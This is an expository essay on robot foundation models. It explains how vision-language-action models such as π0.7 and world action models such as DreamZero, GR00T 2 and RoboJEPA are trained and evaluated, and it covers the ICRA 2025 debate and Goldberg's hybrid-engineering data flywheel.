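Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) argues that construction, surgery and warehouse work each require their own company, and that none of these companies could succeed if each had to solve physical intelligence from scratch. Physical Intelligence now sells access to its models on this basis. Investors seem willing to back the idea. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion.

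### One control step, from camera to motors

Physical Intelligence's models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To make one, developers take a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text mostly from the web, and train it further to output robot movements. RT-2, from 2023, is the simplest example. At each step, as Lee describes it, Google's software prompted the model with a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. From these, a single network generated a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", just as it would generate text. Most of the numbers set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle started again. A simple task could take dozens of cycles.

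π0.7, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, divides the work between two networks. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a backbone of 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which began as Google's Gemma 3 VLM, and a smaller "action expert" of 860 million parameters, which produces the movements. Suppose a two-armed robot has to peel vegetables.

The robot supplies up to four camera views, from the front, the two wrists and sometimes the rear, with up to six frames from each, taken one second apart. A vision encoder cuts the frames into patches and turns them into lists of numbers called tokens. It compresses the older frames so that six frames take up no more tokens than one. The instruction and the robot's current joint positions also become tokens.

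The tokens then pass through the backbone's layers. In each layer, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of their values to update the token. This operation, called attention, allows the word "peeler", for example, to pick up information from the part of the picture that shows the peeler.

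The action expert adds 50 tokens, one for each of the next 50 movements. These tokens start as random noise and attend to each other and to the backbone's tokens. In five passes, the expert turns the noise into an action chunk of 50 target positions, which covers one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then switches to a new chunk. A simple feedback controller drives the motors to each target. If the developers choose to command gripper positions instead of joint angles, the software solves the inverse kinematics first. Both the feedback controller and the inverse kinematics are kept from the classical pipeline.

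The arm has to keep moving while the network computes, so it follows the old chunk until the next one is ready. On one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, computing a chunk takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and up to 127 with the extra frames and images. During training, the developers simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the network learns to produce chunks that continue smoothly from movements already under way.

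### Movements as words

Training adjusts the parameters θ to achieve

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

Here a_{t:t+H} is the recorded chunk of movements starting at time t, o_{t−T:t} is what the robot has recently sensed, C_t is the context (the instruction and anything else in the prompt), and E_D is the average over the training data. Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed and what it had to do. Language models have the same objective, with the next words in place of movements. The formula has no term for physics or success, so anything the policy learns about peelers has to come from the recordings or from the VLM's earlier training.

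To use this objective, developers have to decide how the network represents the probabilities of different movements. RT-2 divides the range of each number in a movement command into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. The network predicts these tokens one after another. If it gives the recorded token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and at a probability of 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. Because movements are now tokens, like words, the VLM needs no new parts and training works exactly as it does for text.

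The method breaks down on fast, delicate work. Two arms, each controlled by seven numbers, need 700 tokens for one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Most of these tokens are nearly the same as the ones before them, because an arm hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect with a toy problem in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the number of steps used to sample the same curves rose from 25 to 800, the error rose steeply, until the network only copied the first value over and over. Copying the previous token gives a low loss, so training has little left to correct.

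One method for turning robot movements into tokens borrows from image compression. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding removes most of the fast ones, and a text-compression method called byte-pair encoding merges common combinations into single tokens. The slow waves come first, so the network predicts the overall shape of the movement before the details. With these tokens, a version of π0 matched the original in as little as a fifth of the training time.

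However, the network still had to generate the tokens one after another. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement on a consumer graphics card. A robot that used the method took twice as long to clear a table as one that used the paper's own. Work on better tokens continues. *FASTer* (2025) generates them in blocks to save time, and *ActionPiece* (2026) tries to give similar tokens to similar movements.

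### Why the average of two good movements can be a bad one

The obvious alternative is to have the network output the positions directly and train it on squared error. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a mug. Half the demonstrators reach around it on the right, which we can call +1, and half on the left, −1. If the network outputs x, its average squared error is

½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1

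The squared error is smallest at x = 0, where the gripper hits the bottle. Choosing either side would double the error, from 1 to 2. The likelihood objective reduces to squared error when the probability has to form a single bell curve of fixed width, and that curve fits best in the middle.

Tokens avoid the problem, because the network can give half the probability to a bin on the left and half to one on the right, and then pick one. Generative models do something similar for continuous movements by starting from random noise, so that different noise can lead to different movements. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a robot that had to push a T-shaped block and could go around either side of it. The policy went left on some runs and right on others, and stayed with one side throughout each run. Predicting a whole sequence of movements together helped, because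 a policy that picks again at every moment can jitter between the two sides.

π0.7 uses a close relative of diffusion called flow matching. In training, the software takes a recorded movement A, draws some random noise ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture along with the observations o, and predicts the velocity that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is

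L = ‖v_θ(A(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

averaged over many draws. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, which would send their own update rule the wrong way. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give it as A − ε.)

For example, a demonstration that passes the bottle on the right has A = 1. If ε = −0.5 and τ = 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, and the correct velocity is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. If the network predicts 1.2, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09. Moving from 0.1 at the correct velocity for the remaining 0.6 gives 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1, which matches the demonstration.

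When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim at. The software starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and repeatedly applies

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ v_θ(A(τ), o)

The table shows a perfectly trained network working through the bottle problem in five steps of δ = 0.2, starting from a noise value of 0.5.

| τ | Current value | Predicted velocity | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
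| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

Flow matching still uses a squared error, and at first the network's predicted velocity points toward the average, because pure noise carries no information about which side to take. As τ grows, a positive value becomes much more likely to have come from a demonstration on the right, and the velocity turns that way. Starting from −0.5, the same procedure ends at −1, and only a starting noise value of exactly zero would lead into the bottle.

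This standard explanation of why diffusion and flow policies work so well may be mostly wrong. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, the ones that needed high precision. They also averaged 64 samples from a trained flow policy. If the policy had learned distinct alternatives, averaging them ought to send the gripper into the bottle. On three tasks, averaging lowered success by no more than four percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. Even where the left and right routes were equally good, the sampled movements formed a single cluster. Pan and colleagues attributed flow's advantage to refining the answer in several steps, with supervision at each step and some noise during training.

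One of their results, however, suggests that the variety of human behaviour may explain some of flow's advantage. Flow beat regression by 78% to 58% on human demonstrations, but by only 72% to 64% on new demonstrations that they recorded from a policy with its randomness switched off. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes the middle view that a task offers several valid movements at some moments but not at others. Benchmark data is also far less varied than Physical Intelligence's thousands of hours from many operators and robots, where different ways of doing a task should be more common.

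### Protecting what the language model knows

When developers attach an action expert to a trained VLM, the expert's parameters start out random. Training passes corrections, called gradients, backwards through the network. At first, the corrections that come through the expert are close to meaningless, and they can damage what the backbone has learned. Driess and colleagues found that π0, which has this design, tended to ignore instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish. It also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their improved model to clear a table about equally well. Freezing the backbone didn't work, because a VLM that has never seen robot data lacks the information that the expert needs.

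Their solution, which π0.7 also uses, is to block the gradients between the two networks. The expert can read the backbone's keys and values through attention, but training treats these as fixed numbers, so no correction flows back. The backbone would then learn nothing about robots. It therefore has its own task of predicting the same movements as FAST tokens, along with ordinary questions about text and images. The total loss is

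L = −Σ log p(next token) + ‖v_θ − (A − ε)‖²

where the first term trains the backbone and the second trains the expert. When the robot is working, it uses only the expert's continuous movements. The combination therefore trains almost as fast as a token model and runs as fast as a flow model, for about 20% more computation per training step.

The evidence for blocking the gradients is good but not uniform. In the drawer task, where the robot had to put named objects away in an unfamiliar kitchen, models without the block followed instructions noticeably worse. On some other tasks, these models followed instructions well as long as their training data included ordinary images and text. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the full method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, but each score has a margin of error of 0.09. Driess and colleagues describe their model's instruction-following as "still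 far from perfect".

### Learning from failed attempts

A large collection of robot data inevitably includes slow, clumsy and failed attempts, which developers usually filter out. Flow matching alone doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that reproduces the data faithfully also reproduces the failures. Ai and colleagues kept the bad data and described it in the prompt.

A π0.7 prompt contains the overall task, such as peeling vegetables, and the current subtask, such as picking up the peeler. Either a person or a second model with the same architecture can supply the subtask. The prompt also includes the length of the episode in time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the episode. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes.

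The prompt can also include up to three subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. These images can show details that an instruction leaves out, such as how to grip the handle when opening a fridge. In training, most of them are real frames from later in the same recording. When the robot is running, a separate image generator produces them from the current view. The generator has 14 billion parameters and was trained partly on video of people. Producing the images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, and the robot keeps moving while it waits. The system makes new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

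Suppose that in 100 recordings of the same situation, the robot grasps the peeler cleanly 70 times and fumbles 30 times. A policy that matches the data without labels will fumble 30% of the time. Labels let the network learn which movements go with mistakes and which don't. When the robot is in use, the developers always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false", and ask for a speed near the fast end of the recordings. The policy then produces movements like those in the 70 clean grasps.

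The 30 fumbles are still useful because they show the network a peeler that has slid across the table, which it would rarely see in perfect demonstrations. The mistake label covers only part of an episode, so a good recovery after a fumble can count as correct behaviour. This has roughly the same effect as DAgger, in which an expert is asked for corrections, except that here the corrections come from data the company already had.

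The developers can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each denoising step the software makes one prediction with the labels and one without, and combines them as

v = v_with + β(v_with − v_without)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2. This pushes the movement further in whatever direction distinguishes good episodes from average ones. The formula needs a network that works with or without labels, so in training the developers leave parts of the prompt out at random. They include subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples, because a network that can see both the present and the future mostly has to work out what movement connects them, which is an easier problem.

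Ai and colleagues tested the labels on a laundry task. They ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, whereas without them the extra data could make a model worse. This is a direct test of the idea, though on only one task. Labels also can't supply a good movement for a situation in which every recorded movement was bad.

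The labels also let the company train π0.7 on runs by its earlier models, including specialists improved on single tasks by reinforcement learning. π0.7 roughly matches those specialists without task-specific training. But it learned partly from their recordings, so this result doesn't show that a company could have skipped building the specialists.

### What the position predicts

If the position is right, a new task should need less new data with each generation of model. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was still telling customers to collect demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it and use the failures to decide what to collect next. One customer, the robot maker Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal or plastic spacers. That is quick by the standards of robotics, but if similar jobs still take four days several models from now,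 general training isn't working as its advocates say.

Varied data should also improve performance on tasks it doesn't contain. Ai and colleagues report that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt π0.7 on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. The case for one large model would be weaker if performance levelled off as the amount of varied data grew, or if specialists trained from scratch at the same total cost kept outperforming it. This is hard to test because, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can be sure which tasks are really new to a model trained on so much data. Outsiders should therefore choose the tasks.

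Tedrake's observation suggests that robots should keep getting better at recovering from mistakes as their training data grows, without special programming. If robots trained on ten times the data still cannot recover when a mug slips, then the recovery seen with the apple slicer was a special case.

If Sutton is right, hand-designed parts will gradually disappear. So far the trend is mixed. π0.7 has far fewer of them than a classical system but more than RT-2, which had no separate action expert, quality scores or subgoal images. But each addition arguably lets π0.7 use more data, which is what Sutton recommends.

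Finally, the VLA could be the wrong kind of large model. A world action model predicts the future scene as well as the robot's movements. One such model topped the RoboDojo-Sim benchmark, ahead of models from NVIDIA, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, according to a December 2026 Chinese news report, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线*. Its average success rate was only 36.05%, so no design is close to solving that benchmark. If such models keep their lead, that would weaken the case for the VLA, but not the case for training one large model on robot data.

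## The case for robots that predict the results of their actions

People who build world action models think a robot should first learn how the world changes, mostly from video, and then use that knowledge to work out its movements. A network that predicts such changes is called a world model. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Developers can now start from large video generators, which have already learned a lot about how things move.

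They argue that the still images and text used to train VLAs contain too little information about motion and contact. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's paper on a model called DreamZero, gives two examples. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned what she looks like from web images and how to move things from robot data. It cannot untie a shoelace unless the robot data includes untying. A captioned photograph of a shoelace is enough to identify the task, but it doesn't show which end to pull or how the loop slides through the knot. A VLA has to learn that from robot demonstrations, which are its scarcest data.

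A video generator, by contrast, is trained to predict how things move from one frame to the next in an enormous number of videos. The difference between VLAs and video generators has narrowed, though. π0.7 takes several recent frames as input, and its subgoal images come from a generator trained partly on video of people.

### Predicting the video and the movements together

Earlier robots that used video prediction usually worked in two stages, as *Action Images* (2026) describes: one model predicted the future frames, and the software then derived actions from them. DreamZero does both in one network. Write o for the camera frames, a for the movements, c for the instruction, q for the robot's joint positions and H for the length of an action chunk that starts at time l. The network learns the joint probability

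π(o_{l:l+H}, a_{l:l+H} | o_{0:l}, c, q_l) = π(o_{l:l+H} | o_{0:l}, c, q_l) × π(a_{l:l+H} | o_{0:l+H}, q_l)

The first factor is the probability of a future video, given the robot's task and what it has seen. The second is the probability of the robot's movements, given that video. Engineers call this second step inverse dynamics because it works backward from a result to the actions that would cause it.

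Because of this split, people who hold this view expect to need fewer demonstrations. The first factor doesn't include movements, so a video of somebody else doing the task can improve it. The second doesn't include an instruction, so the robot can improve it by moving around without a task. Ye and colleagues tested both. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. With 30 minutes of unstructured "play" on a new robot, a model trained on a different robot could control the new one and still attempt tasks it had no demonstrations of.

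In each control cycle, the software joins the camera views into a single picture and compresses it. It fills the next stretch of video and the next action chunk with random noise, and the network removes the noise from both together, using the same flow matching that π0.7 uses for movements alone. The robot carries out the chunk while the network generates the next one. The software then replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with the actual camera frames. This repeats about seven times a second.

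DreamZero trained on only about 500 hours of robot data. In new places and on new tasks, it averaged more than twice the progress of the best pretrained VLAs. Some of this advantage may come from size, since DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and π0.7 has about 5 billion. Ye and colleagues themselves found that larger video models gave better predictions and actions. *Action Images* argues that adding separate modules for movements leaves much of the video model's knowledge unused, so it draws the movements as images that the video model can produce directly.

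### GR00T 2

At NVIDIA's GTC conference, Jensen Huang previewed a robot model based on the DreamZero research, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*. On 9 November 2026, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. Cosmos now does more than generate video. Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, was trained on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and recordings of human and robot actions, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026). The action data allows Cosmos 3 to predict what a robot should do next as well as how the scene will look.

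GR00T 2 trained mostly on video of people. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) lists 402,730 hours of egocentric (first-person) video, 10,184 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. Teleoperation is only about 5% of the total. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the egocentric video. 易's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, describes a controlled comparison in which average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added more human video.

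The main test used 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the target robot. NVIDIA first ran the model as it was, then fine-tuned it on one demonstration per task, and then on five. Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data per task, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. NVIDIA also tested demonstrations from different bodies, help from a second model, and a smaller version called Turbo that runs on the robot's own computer.

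| Test | Demonstrations or help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks new to the robot | None | 40% average success |
| The same 50 tasks | One demonstration per task | 71% average success |
| The same 50 tasks | Five demonstrations per task | 95% average success |
| Line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, using a five-fingered hand | Human demonstrations only | 65% |
| Assemble a toy truck with a YAM robot arm | Hand-held gripper demonstrations only | 60% |
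| Assemble three kinds of toy | GR00T 2 alone | 71 to 84 of 100, depending on the toy |
| The same three toys | A reasoning model plans and checks the work | 97 or 98 of 100 |
| Short tasks with a YAM arm | None | 40% |
| The same short tasks | Marks on the picture show where to grasp and release | 92% |
| Serve popcorn with a humanoid (Turbo) | Not stated | 48 of 48 |
| Clear a table with a humanoid (Turbo) | Not stated | 93% |

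*Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's announcement (Docca, 2026), leads with a different figure for the first row, the 40 of 50 tasks that GR00T 2 completed at least once without task-specific demonstrations. This is easy to confuse with the 40% success rate. GR00T 2 never completed the other ten tasks, so it must have averaged about 50% on the forty it did complete. A robot that fails half the time is not much use in a kitchen, but a few years ago a policy like ALOHA's had no chance at a task outside its training.

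The 50 tasks were new to the robot, but people in the 400,000 hours of human video probably did many similar things. The 40% therefore measures how well skills carry over from people and other robots, which is the goal for supporters of this view. It does not measure how well the model handles a task that no one in its data has done. 易 notes that the target robot also still needs some general movement data of its own, even when a person demonstrates the task.

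The result with five demonstrations seems the most important, because three minutes of data per task is very little. The jobs are too different for a fair comparison with Almond's four days on its spacers. The rows about marks and the reasoning model suggest where GR00T 2 is weak. Success on short tasks more than doubled when the picture showed where to grasp and where to let go, so more of the failures probably came from choosing the wrong place than from moving badly. Choosing the right place requires knowledge about objects and instructions, which VLAs are supposed to be good at.

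GR00T 2 ranks among the top three models on four robot benchmarks, and Docca names Foxconn, Siemens and the laundry-robot developer Nexuni among the companies applying or testing it. Other developers have taken the same approach. Runway, which makes video generators, released *Praxis-1*, an open-weight world action model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) published the data and code for *Open-HumanWAM* along with the models. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the models' success rate on 20 real tasks, without demonstrations, from 20.0% to 30.5%. That supports NVIDIA's finding that human video helps, though the gain is modest for so much video.

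### Searching for actions that reach a goal

A robot can also start with possible actions, predict where they lead and keep the ones that lead to the goal. Meta's RoboJEPA works this way. Its name refers to the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than the image itself. The reasoning is that most of a picture, such as the grain of a table top or the flicker of a lamp, is hard to predict and makes no difference to the task.

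Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, start from an encoder that Meta had already trained on video, and they leave it unchanged. It turns each camera view into a grid of patches and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers, called features. A second network, the predictor g_θ, takes the features z, actions a and joint states s up to the present and returns the features of the next frame:

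ẑ_{t+1} = g_θ(z_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, s_{≤t})

Feeding each prediction back in gives the frame after that, and so on for as many steps as the plan needs.

To give the robot a task, somebody supplies a picture of the finished result, and the encoder turns it into goal features z_g. The robot then looks for the sequence of H actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

a*_{t:t+H−1} = arg min ‖ẑ_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H−1}) − z_g‖₁

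The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose there were only three features and the goal was (4, 1, 2). A plan with the predicted result (3, 1, 4) has a distance of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and one with the predicted result (4, 0, 2.5) has a distance of 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the second plan is better. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random sequences, scores them all, keeps the best few, draws new ones near those and repeats. The software searches again at every time step, with a new camera image.

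A recording of a dropped mug is as useful for training the predictor as one of a clean grasp, because both show what the actions led to. No part of this method copies a demonstrator, so the developers don't need quality labels of the kind π0.7 uses. However, every task needs a goal image. An image can show a cup on a saucer, but it is hard to see how one could specify stirring a sauce for five minutes.

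Zholus and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such models improve predictably with scale. They trained predictors from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded actions. On data held out from training, the prediction error L fell with the training computation C according to

L(C) = A C^(α − γ ln C) + E

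where E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ (ln C)²

An ordinary scaling law has γ = 0 and plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The extra term lets the line bend. The formula also predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it.

The robots' performance improved along with the predictions. Over more than 50,000 test episodes, mostly reaching, grasping, pushing and placing, success in simulation rose with computation, closely matching the fall in prediction error. On a real Franka arm, larger models were better at grasping, lifting, and picking and placing. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, which had at least 2 billion parameters, could solve tasks that involved handling objects. These tasks often require the robot to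 first move away from the state shown in the goal image, for example to fetch the object, so its predictions have to stay accurate over several steps.

This result is useful because testing on real robots is slow, and developers who can trust the prediction error can compare models without running those tests. But the law describes predictors built on one particular encoder. With Meta's previous encoder, V-JEPA 2, performance did not scale predictably, so the law does not hold for world models in general. The tasks are also much simpler than GR00T 2's toy assemblies.

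### When the prediction is wrong

Video generators learn to produce convincing pictures, but these can be physically impossible, such as a mug rising without the fingers closing on it. DreamZero's movements follow its predicted video closely, so if the video contains this error, the robot will lift an empty hand. Ye and colleagues accept this dependence and are hopeful because it reduces improving the robot to improving the video. Their results with larger video models fit that view, as do RoboJEPA's, where larger models preserved much more detail about objects and contact.

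Better video can't supply information that the camera doesn't record. For example, a light grip and a crushing one may look identical. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" partly because later models might also predict touch or force.

RoboJEPA avoids drawing impossible pictures, but its predictions can still lead it to choose a bad plan. Its search picks the plan with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be wrong. Searching more candidate plans makes this more likely. Larger models helped here too. Those with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

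Errors also build up over long predictions, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. DreamZero replaces the predicted frames with real ones after every chunk, so an error in one predicted video cannot carry over into the next. RoboJEPA addresses the problem during training, taking half of its loss from ordinary one-step predictions and half from long predictions in which the model continues from its own output. Both methods are sensible, but neither removes the problem entirely. Real frames correct the network's memory but not the robot's position, so the robot can still drift off course, as in plain imitation. And a planner that predicts twenty steps ahead needs twenty good predictions in a row, however often it starts again.

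### Running at control speed

Generating video takes far more computation than generating a few dozen joint positions. Ye and colleagues had to make DreamZero 38 times faster to produce seven chunks a second. Without that speedup, each chunk would have taken more than five seconds, and the robot might have dropped the mug before the next one was ready. They sped it up by splitting the work across processors, reusing earlier results, storing numbers at lower precision and using fewer steps to remove noise.

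GR00T 2 Turbo takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid, and a much faster controller turns the output into movement. At its slowest, π0.7 takes about as long on a data-centre chip. The objection that world action models are too slow is therefore much weaker now, at least for the smaller versions.

Searching for a good sequence of actions still takes a lot of computation. If the robot tries 200 sequences of five actions and refines them over five rounds, the predictor has to run 5,000 times for one decision. Many of those runs can happen in parallel, and RoboJEPA needs only one pass through the network per predicted step, while a video generator needs several. But a policy that outputs movements directly will always need less computation at the moment of acting.

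### Generalist's objection

Generalist, a company that trains robot models, raises a more basic doubt in an essay on its model GEN-1. It argues that developers started from vision-language models because they had too little robot data, and that starting from video is "another crutch". Generalist has more than half a million hours of physical interaction data and trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. It also wrote that "world models are having their moment in early 2026", as VLAs did from 2023 to 2025, and that bandwagons are part of academic research. It would rather measure progress by a goal, such as 99% success on a new task after about an hour of robot data, than by the type of model.

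Generalist objects to the label, and to the assumption that a robot model has to begin as something else, more than to prediction itself. It has published on world models since 2023, and says it has spent over a year combining ideas from them with ideas from VLAs. Its results are good enough to take the argument seriously. Le Fil Robotique reports that a later model, GEN-1.5, averaged 59% success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without fine-tuning.

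The crutch argument doesn't yet matter in practice for most laboratories, because they don't have half a million hours of data. GR00T 2 used 23,500 hours of teleoperation and Ma and colleagues used 14,600 hours of robot data, and at that scale human video clearly helped. The disagreement is over whether it would still help with twenty or thirty times as much data. A fair test would train the same network twice on Generalist's data, starting once from a video generator and once from random parameters.

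## The case for combining learning with classical engineering

Some roboticists expect that general-purpose robots will eventually run on large trained models, but doubt that anyone can build them by training such a model first. They would start with robots that combine trained networks with explicit models of geometry and physics, because those robots can do paid work now. The data those robots record on the job would then help train more general ones. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of this plan. He moderated the ICRA debate in which Rus and Tedrake argued for data. He also co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

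### The ICRA debate

At the robotics conference ICRA in 2019, roboticists debated the motion that the pervasiveness of deep learning was an impediment to scientific insight, according to Robohub's *The future of robotics research*. At the 2025 conference in Atlanta, the motion was that "data will solve robotics and automation". "Data" had a fairly narrow meaning in this debate. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science Robotics*, describes the subject as model-free methods, which use large sets of demonstrations to train the networks that control robots.

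Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech joined Rus and Tedrake in favour of the motion. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against it. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, an account based on the recording, that each speaker argued an assigned side for three minutes and then moved gradually to a personal view. All six ended up somewhere between the two sides, so their opening arguments don't reliably show what they believe.

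Kaelbling argued that intelligence combines data with priors, meaning whatever the designers build in before training, and that the question is how much of each a robot needs. She thinks data can reveal patterns, but only models provide understanding. Without models, she said, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." This matters most when a failure could hurt someone. If a planner has an accurate map of the obstacles, an engineer can check that a path misses all of them before the arm moves. With a purely trained policy, the engineer has to rely mostly on how it performed in earlier runs. When an audience member asked about safety, Goldberg mentioned a demonstration in which a lightweight robot shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, using no learning.

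Billard objected that robotics differs from vision and language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Scaling up data without any underlying structure therefore risks producing brittle robots. In *Which AI for robotics?*, Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and Beetz (2025) make a similar point about how much harder it is to act in the physical world than to analyse data. In the debate, Billard compared a dataset to a library, which is useful only to someone who reads the books and extracts their knowledge. She added that students need good examples more than they need many, and that data is informative only if it contains something new. Supporters of large models could accept much of this, since π0.7 also benefited most from varied data. They could choose data carefully and still keep collecting it.

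Park wanted to build in structure from physics and biology, such as the principles of force, compliance (how much something gives under pressure) and hierarchical control. One form of built-in structure is equivariance. If a mug turns by 30 degrees, the correct grasp turns by the same angle, and a network with this rule built in doesn't need demonstrations of the mug at every angle. Park also objected to the energy and water that large models consume, and to the tedium of recording demonstrations by hand. He worried that a robot that copes with more than 99 per cent of situations could still fail catastrophically in the rest. He accepted that learning is here to stay, but said that a model with all the necessary structure would no longer be a foundation model. That distinction seems mostly a matter of definition, since developers could still train an equivariant network on varied data and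 reuse it for many tasks.

Garg argued that robotics is a collection of communities with their own methods, and that data gives them a common base. In his view, trying to model every constraint of a complex task first leads to "analysis paralysis", so empirical work has to come before the theory. MIT CSAIL reports that he prefers a hybrid approach. He described robots that handled objects collaboratively. When trained only on raw data, they struggled with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could anticipate.

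Wang, who attended, thought most of the audience leaned towards "false", but Wang was also on that side and gives no count. The two sides are hard to separate, as an audience question about synthetic data showed. Developers often generate such data with a simulator, which is itself a model that engineers wrote.

### Goldberg's flywheel

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) agrees with Sutton that end-to-end models, which go from sensor readings to motor commands without hand-designed steps in between, will eventually surpass engineered ones. But he disputes how soon this will happen. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that the humanoid surgeons and butlers that technology leaders promise won't arrive within two, five or even ten years.

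His reason is the shortage of data. He estimates the gap at 100,000 years of robot experience and thinks teleoperation is too slow to fill it. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but most repeat one welding or painting task, and their owners save few of the recordings. General-purpose robots would record the varied data that developers need, but they don't exist yet.

To escape this circle, Goldberg would start with a job in which the objects vary a lot but the task and surroundings don't. A company builds a robot for that job by combining trained networks with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, or GOFE: inverse kinematics, motion planning, feedback controllers and filters that clean up noisy sensor readings. The engineered parts make the robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then records data all day while the customer pays for its work, and the company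 uses the data to improve it and teach it related skills. Those skills bring in more customers and more varied data, in a loop called the data flywheel.

For the plan to work, robots that combine learning with classical engineering must be more reliable than robots that rely on learning alone, at least for now, and skills must carry over from each job to the next. Goldberg's two examples are Ambi and the robotaxi company Waymo.

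### Sorting packages at Ambi

An Ambi sorting robot picks packages out of clutter with suction cups. It first has to know how far away every surface is. Two cameras see the same point at slightly different places in their images, and the distance Z follows from the size of that shift, the disparity d:

Z = fB/d

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels and B is the distance between them. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart. A disparity of 100 pixels puts the package 100 centimetres away. If the software gets the match wrong by one pixel and finds 99, the answer is 101 centimetres, and a suction cup sent there would miss by a centimetre. The formula is ordinary geometry, but finding the matching points on a plain brown box is hard, so Ambi uses a trained network for that part.

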